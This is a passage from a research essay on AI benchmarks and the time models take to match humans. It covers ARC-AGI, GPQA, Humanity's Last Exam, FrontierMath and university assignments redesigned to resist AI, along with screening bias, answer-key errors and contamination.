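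The lag depends on which harness counts as the task's own conditions. Under the rules published in March, that is the Standard harness, and Astra has not reached the human baseline on it. But the Provider Adapter lets the model remember what it worked out on the previous turn, as human testers could. Removing that memory makes the comparison with people less fair, even if it makes comparisons between models simpler. The Provider Adapter also passes Chollet's test, because OpenAI offers the same settings to all its customers. Its 99.9% score is therefore the better figure for dating when a machine caught up with people. Although that is slightly below the maximum, Astra has caught up because it needs fewer actions than people on nearly every level.

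The choice of harness hardly affects how Astra compares with the average tester. Astra scored 62.7% on the private games even in the Standard harness, while OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier.

| Test | Published | Human comparison | Result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | average person, 64.2% | 82.8%, December 2024 | 5 years 1 month |
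| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | two testers, 97% and 98% | 97.5%, by July 2026 | at most 6 years 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | average person, 60–75% | 84.6%, February 2026 | about 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, either harness | March 2026 | average tester, about 48% | 62.7% or 99.9%, September 2026 | about 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | March 2026 | median successful player, 100% | 99.9%, September 2026 | about 5 months |
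| ARC-AGI-3, Standard | March 2026 | median successful player, 100% | 62.7%, September 2026 | right-censored after about 5 months |

Other harnesses have produced similar numbers. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. A vendor's claim about its own product calls for caution, especially since ARC Prize has released a harness that scores 100% on the public games just by replaying human moves. Competition entries, which have to run within nine hours, score much lower. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports an official score of 16.53% on hidden games.

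### Ability to generalise, or practice at the format

Chollet meant a high score to show that a system could handle tasks it had not prepared for, but developers may have achieved high scores by preparing for the format. The three lags are consistent with either explanation, and much of the evidence for preparation comes from ARC Prize itself.

OpenAI trained the o3 preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the puzzles' colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. In 2019, Chollet wrote that a good benchmark should avoid tasks for which developers can generate new data at will, and he thought his puzzles met this standard. By 2024, researchers had a set of 400,000 machine-made puzzles in the same style. A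 developer can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, intentionally or not.

Practice alone cannot explain the rise in scores. Chollet put 800 of the puzzles online in 2019, but language models still scored close to zero on private ones for years. Systems that had trained on many similar puzzles but did no extra work on the one they were solving never scored above 11%. Scores rose once models could search or adapt while answering, and practice on the format then seems to have made the search much more effective.

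A model may also reach the right answer with the wrong rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles, and found that they approached or exceeded human accuracy when given the grids as text. It cautions that this accuracy does not show that the models have grasped the concepts people use. In the single-row example above, a model might have learned "put the 2 next to the 1", which works there but fails when a wall stands between them. *PotARCin* (2026) examines this weakness by testing whether a model that has inferred a rule can reuse it in closely related applications.

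ARC-AGI-3 should be better for distinguishing the two explanations, because it changed the format and showed developers few examples. Its launch scores support the sceptics' view. Within weeks of a system reaching 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, no leading model reached 1% on the new games. The harness accounts for part of that drop, but even if memory had tripled Opus 4.6's score, as it nearly did Sol's, the result would have been only 1.5%. An experiment with custom harnesses also supports their view. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the rest. With such a harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

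Astra's result is the strongest evidence for generalisation in the series, because it came from private games that the designers had made unlike the public ones, in a harness not built for the benchmark. However, the result comes with no account of how Astra was trained. If OpenAI had trained the model on thousands of invented games with hidden rules, Astra might be very good at that kind of game and less good at other unfamiliar tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly objects that Chollet's whole approach may define intelligence so narrowly that the benchmark measures aptitude for one class of puzzle.

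When the o3 results came out, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize has not announced a fourth version, but says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself). Neither is easy for ordinary people, so a benchmark built on them would need a different human baseline from the one all three versions have used.

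## Exam questions written by experts to defeat models

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to be easy for ordinary people. Other researchers have instead asked specialists for questions that hardly anyone outside their field can answer. Each question has one definite answer, so a program can mark it. The hard part is making sure the official answers are right, since few people can check them.

### GPQA: questions that a web search does not answer

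GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", came out in November 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers. Other specialists in the same field and skilled people from outside it then tried the questions.

Levesque and colleagues had called their Winograd schemas "Google-proof" because counting words on the web would not resolve them. In GPQA, the term means that people do poorly even when they can search for the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the non-specialists had unrestricted web access and averaged more than 30 minutes per question, but got only 34% right. Guessing would give 25%. Someone who finds the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest would score k + 0.25 × (1 − k), so a score of 34% corresponds to finding 12% of the answers. GPT-4's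 score of 39% corresponds to 19%.

Specialists scored 65% on GPQA questions in their own fields, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. Most later results are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. The specialists' original scores are a poor human baseline for Diamond because the designers partly used those scores to choose its questions.

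A fair comparison therefore needs different experts. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it reported that newly recruited experts with PhDs scored about 70% on Diamond and o1 scored about 78%. That gives a lag of 10 months, although OpenAI tested both the experts and the model.

GPQA Diamond continued to separate the leading models for about another year. Burnham said on the Epoch AI podcast that o1 brought a big jump, but that GPQA was "only really saturated in winter of 2025", two years after its release. He contrasted it with some mathematics benchmarks that o1 saturated immediately. The best models now score about 96%.

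### How questions got into Humanity's Last Exam

By the time o1 came out, leading models were scoring over 90% on MMLU, an older exam covering many subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, set out to create a much harder exam. They released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025 and intended it to be the final academic benchmark of its kind.

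*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains questions from nearly 1,000 specialists at more than 500 institutions. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted. Questions had to be original, with a short, unambiguous answer that a web search would not quickly find. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds.

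Contributors first had to test each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without images also had to be tested on two other versions of o1. If a question required a typed answer, every model had to get it wrong. On multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam, one model could be right, because it might have guessed. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding more options.

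Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models would fail, and about 13,000 succeeded. Reviewers with graduate degrees then suggested improvements and picked the best questions. The first release had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI, and later checks reduced the public set to 2,500. The method resembles adversarial filtering, except that people wrote the questions and the organisers did not keep filtering until the models scored zero.

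### Why a screened exam starts with low scores

Rejecting questions that current models can answer makes those models look weaker than they are. Suppose specialists write 1,000 questions, and the organisers use model A to screen them. Model A answers 400 correctly, so 600 remain. Model B, from another company, can also answer 400 of the 1,000, but not exactly the same ones, so some of the questions it can answer are among the remaining 600.

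| | All 1,000 questions | The 600 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, during screening | 400 right (40%) | 0 right (0%) |
| Model A, tested again | 400 right (40%) | 60 right (10%) |
| Model B | 400 right (40%) | 100 right (17%) |

Model A scores 10% on the second test because its answers vary between attempts, and some questions stayed in the test only because it happened to get them wrong during screening. Model B does better because nobody removed the questions that only it could answer. If model B were released a few months after model A, the leaderboard would show a rise from 10% to 17% with no improvement in ability.

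The launch scores are roughly what we would expect from this example. The four main models used for screening scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). The best launch score was o3-mini's 13.4% on the text-only questions, and the organisers had not used that model for screening. But they had not used Grok 2 either, and it scored 3.0%, so models left out of screening did not always score higher.

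Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Their figures don't show what the models would have scored on an unscreened exam. Fewer than one in five of the 70,000 attempts produced a question that passed, but those attempts may include many versions of the same question.

Screening cannot explain most of the later rise in scores. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the revised paper published in *Nature*, gives 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.3% for GPT-5. In early 2026, *Watson & Holmes* (2026) put the top leaderboard score at about 38%, still below the 50% that the designers had thought plausible by the end of 2025. By September 2026, the best text-only score was 61.4%. A model with that score can answer most of the questions that the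 screening models failed, which takes more than luck or a different set of strengths.

Contamination could explain some of the rise, since developers have had access to the public questions since launch. The organisers keep a private set to check for this. The *Nature* version also found that accuracy rose with the length of a model's reasoning up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell. Longer reasoning may not have caused the fall, because models may reason longest on the questions that are hardest for them.

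The exam's designers wrote of a gap between models and human experts, but they reported no measured human score with their results. The threshold for overtaking is therefore a score of 90%, which no model had reached after 20 months. The *Nature* version no longer claims that the exam is the last of its kind. Its abstract still gives the full name, but the main text calls the benchmark HLE and gives "Humanity's Last Exam" as the original meaning of the abbreviation.

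### The dispute over chemistry and biology answers

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents to search scientific papers, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used one of its agents together with independent specialists. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

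One disputed question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a few atoms. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a forum user, Metacelsus, cited the question as an example of contributors aiming for "gotchas" instead of depth.

Ríos traces the errors to the rule that models had to fail each question. A question with a wrong official answer is very likely to pass this screening, because a model that answers it correctly is marked as having failed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and the screening models can answer 80% of the other 950. Screening leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. If the models could answer only 40% of the sound questions,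 the share would be 8%. As models improve, faulty questions therefore make up a larger share of those that pass, unless human reviewers catch them.

The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* identifies this limit as a weakness.

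Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. After two rounds of checks on samples of 200 questions, in which the original contributors could defend their answers, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set's answers. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found 18% disagreement. That figure would have been 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. The team argues that several reviewers are necessary because one may know of a decades-old paper that the others missed. They add that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so a literature search may not confirm them, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

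The argument for using several reviewers is convincing and probably explains part of the gap between 30% and 18%. The point about unpublished experiments is weaker, because the organisers had promised answers that were "unambiguous and easily verifiable". Even by the organisers' own estimate, experts dispute about one answer in seven. The organisers have since announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will keep correcting and extending. A separate project, HLE-Verified, used specialists and models to check the questions and confirmed 668 of them, or 27% of the exam, in its first stage, according to the summary quoted by OpenTrain. The questions not confirmed at that stage aren't necessarily wrong.

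### How wrong answers limit a score

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes three kinds of fault. A question may have more than one reasonable interpretation, its official answer may be wrong, or the marking program may reject a correct answer because of its format, such as "4.00" instead of "4". These faults also affect much easier tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found errors in 15 benchmarks. In one faulty question, Jake brings six balloons to a park and buys three more there. The question is how many he brought, and the official answer is nine rather than six.

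Suppose ten of the official answers to a 100-question exam are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. A model that answers 88 of the 90 sound questions correctly scores 88%, so it appears to have 12 points left to gain, but correct answers can add only two. As models improve, faulty questions account for a growing share of their apparent errors. Scores then level off below 100%, and the test can look unbeaten even when models answer every sound question correctly.

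Errors in the answer key could prevent a model from ever reaching the 90% threshold on Humanity's Last Exam. If all of the disputed 15.4% of answers were wrong, a model that gave only true answers would score about 85%, and the September score of 61.4% would be about 73% of what was achievable. A score well above 85% would show that many of the disputed answers were right, but only if the model had not seen the official answers in training.

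The best models may already be close to the highest score possible on GPQA Diamond, because some of its official answers may be wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), whose experts reworked 191 of its 198 questions, notes that original validators had doubted the official answers to several of them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of 165 Diamond questions because weaker models answered them almost at random while stronger ones agreed on an answer that differs from the official one. If all six official answers were wrong, the maximum score would be about 96%, which is roughly what the best models score now. But GPQA's designers wrote its wrong options to tempt capable people, so strong models may agree on one because it fooled them too. The statistics cannot distinguish these explanations, so a specialist would have to check each question.

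### FrontierMath and its repaired questions

Epoch AI's FrontierMath uses original mathematics problems instead of exam questions. A model can run code as it works, and it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, so that a computer can mark it. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tiers 1 to 3 form a base set of about 300 problems. Tier 4, added in July 2025, had 50 much harder problems, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says can take experts weeks.

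At launch, the best model scored about 5% on Tier 4. Epoch AI later tested models on the 48 problems it had not made public. GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, GPT-5.2 Pro 31% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%, and by May 2026 the best score was 48%.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of the problems, so contamination is possible. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it could not. The difference is not statistically significant, but contamination would produce the opposite pattern. On Tiers 1 to 3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, which is also not a statistically significant difference.

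On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Of the 50 problems originally in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4 (97.6%). QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

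The scores of 48% in May and 97.6% in September come from different sets of problems, so the difference between them overstates the improvement. In May, a model solved 23 of 48 problems. If all 19 faulty problems were private and impossible to get right, the same model would keep those 23 solutions on the corrected set of 41. It would then score 56% if it solved none of the 12 repaired problems and 85% if it solved all of them. Correcting the test could therefore have raised the score by 8 to 37 percentage points without any progress in AI. On these assumptions, at least 12 points of the rise would still reflect real progress.

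The faults had also made FrontierMath look harder than it was. Epoch AI had earlier run several models many times and concluded that less than 70% of the benchmark was within their reach. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once, but only one of those had not been solved in any other run. The June corrections suggest that some of the problems that seemed beyond the models had official answers that no correct solution would reach. In January 2026, Epoch AI had also found a fault in the marking of one Tier 4 problem, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists models that had already solved it correctly.

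| Test | Published | Comparison | Best documented result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | experts with PhDs, about 70% | about 78%, September 2024 | 10 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 90% mark | 61.4% (text-only), September 2026 | right-censored after 20 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 90% mark | 97.6% (corrected set), September 2026 | about 14 months |

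### Sixty-eight problems that nobody had solved

Epoch AI next used problems with no known answer. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 on 1 September. They come from questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who catalogues those questions, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from 652 that were still open.

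AI systems had already solved some of Erdős's problems, but Bloom had objected to using the whole catalogue as a benchmark because many of the problems were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom add that companies announce their successes but not their failures, so their results are "a numerator without a denominator". A fixed list of problems and a fixed budget make it possible to calculate a success rate. Using unsolved problems also reduces contamination at the start, since a model cannot have memorised a proof that does not exist.

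Epoch AI had no official answers to compare solutions against, so it needed another way to mark them. An earlier benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, used problems whose solutions a program could test, such as finding a graph with certain properties. Most open problems are not like that. Epoch AI also estimated that between 10% and 40% of the problems it used had no solution of the required kind, and it removed two because their checking programs were unreliable. The Erdős set instead requires a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A model can either prove or disprove a conjecture, so false conjectures are still fair problems.

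Each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
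| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The extra attempts raised the total to five solved problems, or 7%, but all the runs together cost more than $220,000, most of it spent on failures. Astra solved two of the five every time, which suggests that more attempts help mainly on a narrow group of problems near the limit of its ability.

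The scores may understate how much mathematics the models can do. When an OpenAI model settled a famous Erdős conjecture in May 2026, the written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to build up a major result that Lean's library lacked. A model might therefore find a proof but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Lean removes the risk of a wrong official answer, but a question can still be stated incorrectly. AI wrote the Lean statements for 18 of the 68 problems, and although Bloom reviewed them, Epoch AI says errors may remain.

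The set also has no human score to compare models with, because nobody had solved any of the problems when Bloom chose them. It can therefore measure whether AI adds to mathematics, but not when AI catches up with people. First Proof, a separate project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, allows a comparison with people because it uses problems that mathematicians have solved without publishing the solutions. In its second round, thirty referees graded proofs from four AI systems and gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

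## University coursework and take-home exams

University teachers cannot switch to unsolved problems once models catch up with the solved ones, as Epoch AI could, because their students have to be able to do the work. Coursework older than the models was not designed to resist them, so the lag can be measured only for assignments that teachers redesigned after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

### What teachers tried

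Faculty Focus' *Designing AI Resistant Assignments in Educational Leadership Courses* passes on one American university's advice to tie assignments to a particular place, ask for evidence of how the student worked, and make students collaborate. Computing teachers in the *ACM COMPUTE 2025 Best Practices Track Proceedings* suggest assigning complex visualisations, programs that analyse a student's own recent activities, and work with in-house software that public AI systems would not know. Each change relied on a particular weakness in the models.

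| Change | Why teachers expected it to hold |
|---|---|
| Recent or local material, in-house software | the model had not seen it in training |
| Personal reflection | the model did not know the student |
| Images and diagrams | early chatbots accepted only text |
| Large projects with connected parts | models handled linked problems poorly |
| Puzzles in which students reorder lines of code | models did badly, and the puzzles were hard to copy into a chatbot |
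| Drafts, logs and accounts of the process | a chatbot's answer had no history behind it |

The first two changes work only if the student gives the model nothing but the question. But a student can paste in the lecture notes, describe a personal experience or let the model invent one. One final-year exam question at the University of Reading asked students to find an object they considered well designed, supply a picture and explain their choice. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) answered it for their study, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, by picking a revolving door, naming it in the prompt and having GPT-4 write the essay.

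Teachers could have found weaknesses in their assignments by trying them on a chatbot first. In 2023, the newsletter AutomatED invited teachers to submit assignments they believed were "AI-immune" and tested them with AI tools. Faculty Focus concludes from the results that teachers have good reason to be confident in an assignment's resistance to AI only if they have tested it this way.

### What models could already do

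Programming courses were vulnerable before ChatGPT existed. In September 2021, researchers gave real exam questions to Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, and compared its answers with those of students who had sat the same exams (Denny, Prather and colleagues, *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI*, 2023). Codex scored 78.3% on 23 introductory programming tasks, better than many of the students. Finnie-Ansley and colleagues published the results in January 2022.

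A whole course is a harder test than an exam because it includes quizzes and larger projects. Researchers collected 599 exercises from three Python courses and let models retry the coding tasks after feedback from an automatic marker. In March 2023, *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?* (2023) reported that the GPT models of the time scored below 70% even on entry-level modules, too low to pass. Three months later, Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Thrilled by Your Progress!*, reported that GPT-4 passed the courses with no human help, while the original GPT-3 had failed them completely.

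*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 5,579 questions from 50 science and engineering courses at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. GPT-4 answered each question eight times, with a different style of prompt each time. The most common of the eight answers, which a student could pick without knowing the subject, was right for 65.8% of questions. At least one of the eight was right for 85.1%, so a student who could recognise a good answer might have done much better. With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4 passed 89% of courses on their multiple-choice questions and 77% on their open ones.

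These figures probably overstate how much of a degree GPT-4 could have completed. Borges and colleagues left out lab work, projects and any question with a diagram or graph, and about 57% of the material they first collected did not qualify. They also didn't penalize wrong answers, though some of the courses do.

Setting harder questions helped only a little. GPT-4's accuracy was 38 percentage points lower on "very hard" bachelor's questions than on "very easy" ones, but only 11.5 points lower on "hard" questions than on "easy" ones. Students also tend to do worse on harder questions, so a teacher who raises the difficulty penalises students who work without AI. The exceptions were some problems with long derivations and calculations, which students handled reasonably well but GPT-4 mostly got wrong.

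That weakness shrank with the next kind of model. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025) describes two take-home exams in the theory of algorithms. Graders marked answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview alongside more than 100 student submissions, without knowing which were which. Although OpenAI released o1-preview only four months after GPT-4o, the newer model was consistently more accurate and passed both exams.

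The Reading study is the most realistic of these tests because the university's ordinary markers graded the work. In summer 2023, Scarfe and colleagues set up accounts for 33 fake students and submitted 63 unedited GPT-4 scripts to five take-home psychology exams. Real students submitted 1,134 scripts. Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts, leaving 94% undetected. The undetected scripts scored on average about five percentage points higher than the students' work, or half a degree class. 16% of real scripts beat the median AI grade.

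GPT-4 did worse than most students on the final-year exam, but the researchers submitted only three AI-written scripts for it. Some of the real students may also have used AI, and neither the markers nor the researchers could tell whether they had. The study therefore compares GPT-4 with the work students were handing in by 2023, which was not necessarily unaided.

### October 2023: chatbots start to read images

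Some teachers uploaded photographs of their assignments, hoping that students would not bother to type out the text. Others turned to visual puzzles such as Parsons problems, in which students put jumbled lines of code in order and leave out any that don't belong. Codex had solved only 51% of these puzzles when given them as text, and the websites that display them make copying awkward.

ChatGPT began accepting images in October 2023 (Polverini and Gregorcic, 2023, *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics*). Starting on 25 October, Hou, Man and colleagues tested it on pictures of six Parsons problems from the earlier Codex research (*More Robots are Coming*, 2023). They showed each problem in four visual styles and made five attempts at each version. GPT-4V, the model behind the new feature, succeeded in 116 of 120 attempts (96.7%), while Google's Bard succeeded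 in 69.2%.

If teachers adopted images in response to ChatGPT, this defence lasted at most 11 months. However, GPT-4V solved only about half the puzzles when Hou and colleagues just asked it to solve the one in the picture. It did better with a longer prompt explaining how Parsons problems work. Students could reuse such a prompt, but not all would have written one. Many also lacked access to the best model. *Evaluating vision-capable chatbots in interpreting kinematics graphs* (2024) notes that free chatbots with image input appeared in early 2024 but did far worse than the paid ChatGPT-4 on a physics test. OpenAI offered GPT-4o for free in May 2024.

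AI took longer to handle images that contained more than text and code. On the physics test, which asks students to interpret graphs of motion, Polverini and Gregorcic found that ChatGPT did about as well as high-school students. It usually proposed a sensible method and then misread the graph. A year later, *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2024) tested models on 9,072 computer-generated problems about pictures of data structures. GPT-4o scored 87.6% on trees, which branch in an orderly way, but 44.7% on graphs, whose points can connect in any pattern. Later models had similar trouble with CAPTCHAs that depend on exact positions. Models therefore had several separate weaknesses in reading images, and the first one they overcame was the one that had protected typed assignments.

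### Redesigned assignments in 2026

In *ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments*, Kaltchenko and Tiwana (2026) set out to write homework that would resist AI but that a computer could still mark. Their course teaches Qiskit, a toolkit for programming quantum computers. They wrote three assignments that gave each student different numbers and required the student to run the program and explain the results.

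An invented example, simplified from the first assignment, shows how the personalisation works. A student's ID generates the starting bits 01100 and instructions to flip the first and fourth bits, then read the result backwards. Flipping gives 11110, and reading backwards gives 01111. Another student gets different bits and a different answer, so copying from a classmate fails. But students can give ChatGPT the same instructions they receive, and the method is the same for everyone.

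The researchers gave ChatGPT each assignment in 50 sessions, acting as a student who makes almost no effort. All 150 submissions passed the course's automatic marker. In the nine sessions with complete records, nobody had to correct the program's logic. Eight of the nine programs stopped at first because an optional drawing package was missing, and one follow-up message fixed each.

The other defences also failed for simple reasons. The second assignment had students apply a mathematical transformation and then reverse it, so the expected output was the same as the input. The marker checked the results and whether the written explanations were present or long enough, but not whether the student understood them. ChatGPT could not predict the readings from a real quantum computer, but a student could run ChatGPT's code on one and paste the readings back into the chat.

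The 150 passes are strong evidence about the three assignments tested but weak evidence about others, because every session on an assignment used the same numbers. Kaltchenko and Tiwana also did not test older models, so their study can't show whether the assignments would have worked a year or two earlier.

Teachers who have used redesigned assignments for longer say the assignments become less effective over time. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) summarises an online workshop for computing teachers that 73 people joined in July 2026. One participant said that AI-resistant programming assignments were no longer possible. The discussion leader thought they were possible but would last perhaps a semester. A cybersecurity teacher who had already made the course harder once reported that AI now solved problems that had required real work from students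 seven or eight months earlier.

Another teacher had noticed that models handled two linked problems badly and built a semester-long project around this weakness, so students had to break the work down before asking a model for help. Akbar and colleagues point out that this design depends on one version of a model. Once a newer model can break problems down for students, the project may still teach them to do it, but a good result will no longer show that they learned it.

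Teachers also take time to respond. According to the faculty survey in *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026), course changes increased about two semesters after language models became widespread in spring 2023. If a resistant assignment lasts one semester and a redesign takes two, courses will spend most semesters using assignments that models can complete.

Few specialists now claim to have found a lasting solution. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) reviewed 27 sources on assessment design and found only one that treated its tasks as work AI does poorly. The review also casts doubt on "authentic" assessment, a remedy many teachers had recommended, in which tasks imitate professional work. In a small experiment at two British universities, making tasks more authentic did not help markers recognise work written with AI.

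### Why the lags are uncertain

| Redesigned task | In use from | Comparison | Result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsons problems as images | after November 2022 | 90% mark | 96.7%, October 2023 | at most 11 months |
| Tree diagrams as images | after November 2022 | 90% mark | 87.6% (GPT-4o), by December 2024 | right-censored after at most 25 months |
| Cybersecurity problems | late 2025 or earlier | teacher's judgement | solved by July 2026 | unknown; resisted until about late 2025 |
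| Personalised Qiskit homework | 2026 | course's pass standard | 150 of 150, by August 2026 | none shown |

The dates in the second column are rough because teachers rarely announce when they start using a format. The comparisons with students are even weaker, because few courses publish their students' scores and a pass mark is a poor guide to how the typical student does. A rare exception is POSCOMP, a Brazilian entrance exam for graduate computing courses. *Assessing the Capability of LLMs in Solving POSCOMP Questions* (2025) gives the candidates' 2022 averages by topic, which add up to about 29 correct answers out of 69, or 42%. A model could beat the average candidate on that exam long before it reached 90%.

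Marking adds further uncertainty because Borges and colleagues had GPT-4 grade most of the open answers. Its marks averaged only 2.75 points higher than the teachers', but in one course the two differed by 26 points, enough to turn a fail into a comfortable pass.

Publication delays make models seem to catch up later than they do. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) cites a June 2026 journal article on AI detectors that used text generated in May 2025. A teacher who relied on it would be planning around models more than a year old. Akbar and colleagues put the usual delay in computing education research at 12 to 18 months, longer than most of the redesigned assignments in the table are known to have lasted.

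### Changing the conditions instead

Many universities first responded with rules, often a traffic-light scheme that tells students whether an assignment forbids AI, allows some uses or allows it freely. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) object in *Talk is cheap* that such rules leave the assessment itself unchanged. They call this a discursive approach. In the definition quoted by Duke Kunshan University, its success depends "entirely on student awareness, understanding, and voluntary compliance". A red light on a take-home essay does not stop anyone using a chatbot. Corbin and colleagues want universities to make structural changes to the assessment, so that its validity doesn't depend on students obeying an unenforceable rule.

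The University of Sydney, where Liu works, follows this logic in its "two-lane" policy. Supervised, secure assessments establish what students can do themselves, while open assessments allow them to use AI. Because the open assessments no longer need to resist AI, it matters much less how soon AI can complete them.

Carrigan (2026) replies that Corbin and colleagues undervalue rules. He argues that clear expectations let teachers and students discuss AI openly, allow shared norms to develop and make misconduct procedures more precise, though he accepts that this doesn't solve the problem. These benefits are a good reason to keep the rules, but they don't make an unsupervised grade more reliable evidence of what a student can do.

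Supervised exams appear to expose differences that homework hides. Participants in the 2026 workshop reported that there were more failures on in-person tests in a course with an AI-assisted project, and that one student ranked in the 90th percentile on homework but the 70th on an oral exam. In one set of oral exams, students who had written their own code found the relevant part within 30 seconds, while others spent the full ten minutes searching through what they had submitted. These are individual teachers' reports, and the gaps could partly reflect nerves or differences in the skills the two formats test.

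Several participants were running more supervised assessments than before, but the workshop did not measure how common this is across universities. Even this self-selected group was divided. At registration, 34 of 118 people most wanted to discuss oral or supervised assessment, and 37 chose open-ended tasks or ambitious projects done with AI.

The main objection to examining students individually is the time it takes. One workshop participant spends 20 minutes examining each student on a single question, which adds up to ten hours for a class of 30 and 233 hours, or nearly six working weeks, for a class of 700. Assistants could share the work, but they would need training to grade consistently, and some universities do not let them grade at all. The largest courses are also the most vulnerable to AI. GPT-4 averaged 69.9% on EPFL's largest courses, compared with around 60% on the others.

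Supervision can also exclude people. Oral exams disadvantage students who have difficulty communicating or are working in a second language. Distance students may live many time zones away, and privacy law in some places prevents universities from recording them during remote exams. Hou and colleagues add that automated monitoring can be biased and invade privacy, and that traditional exams favour people who are good at taking exams.

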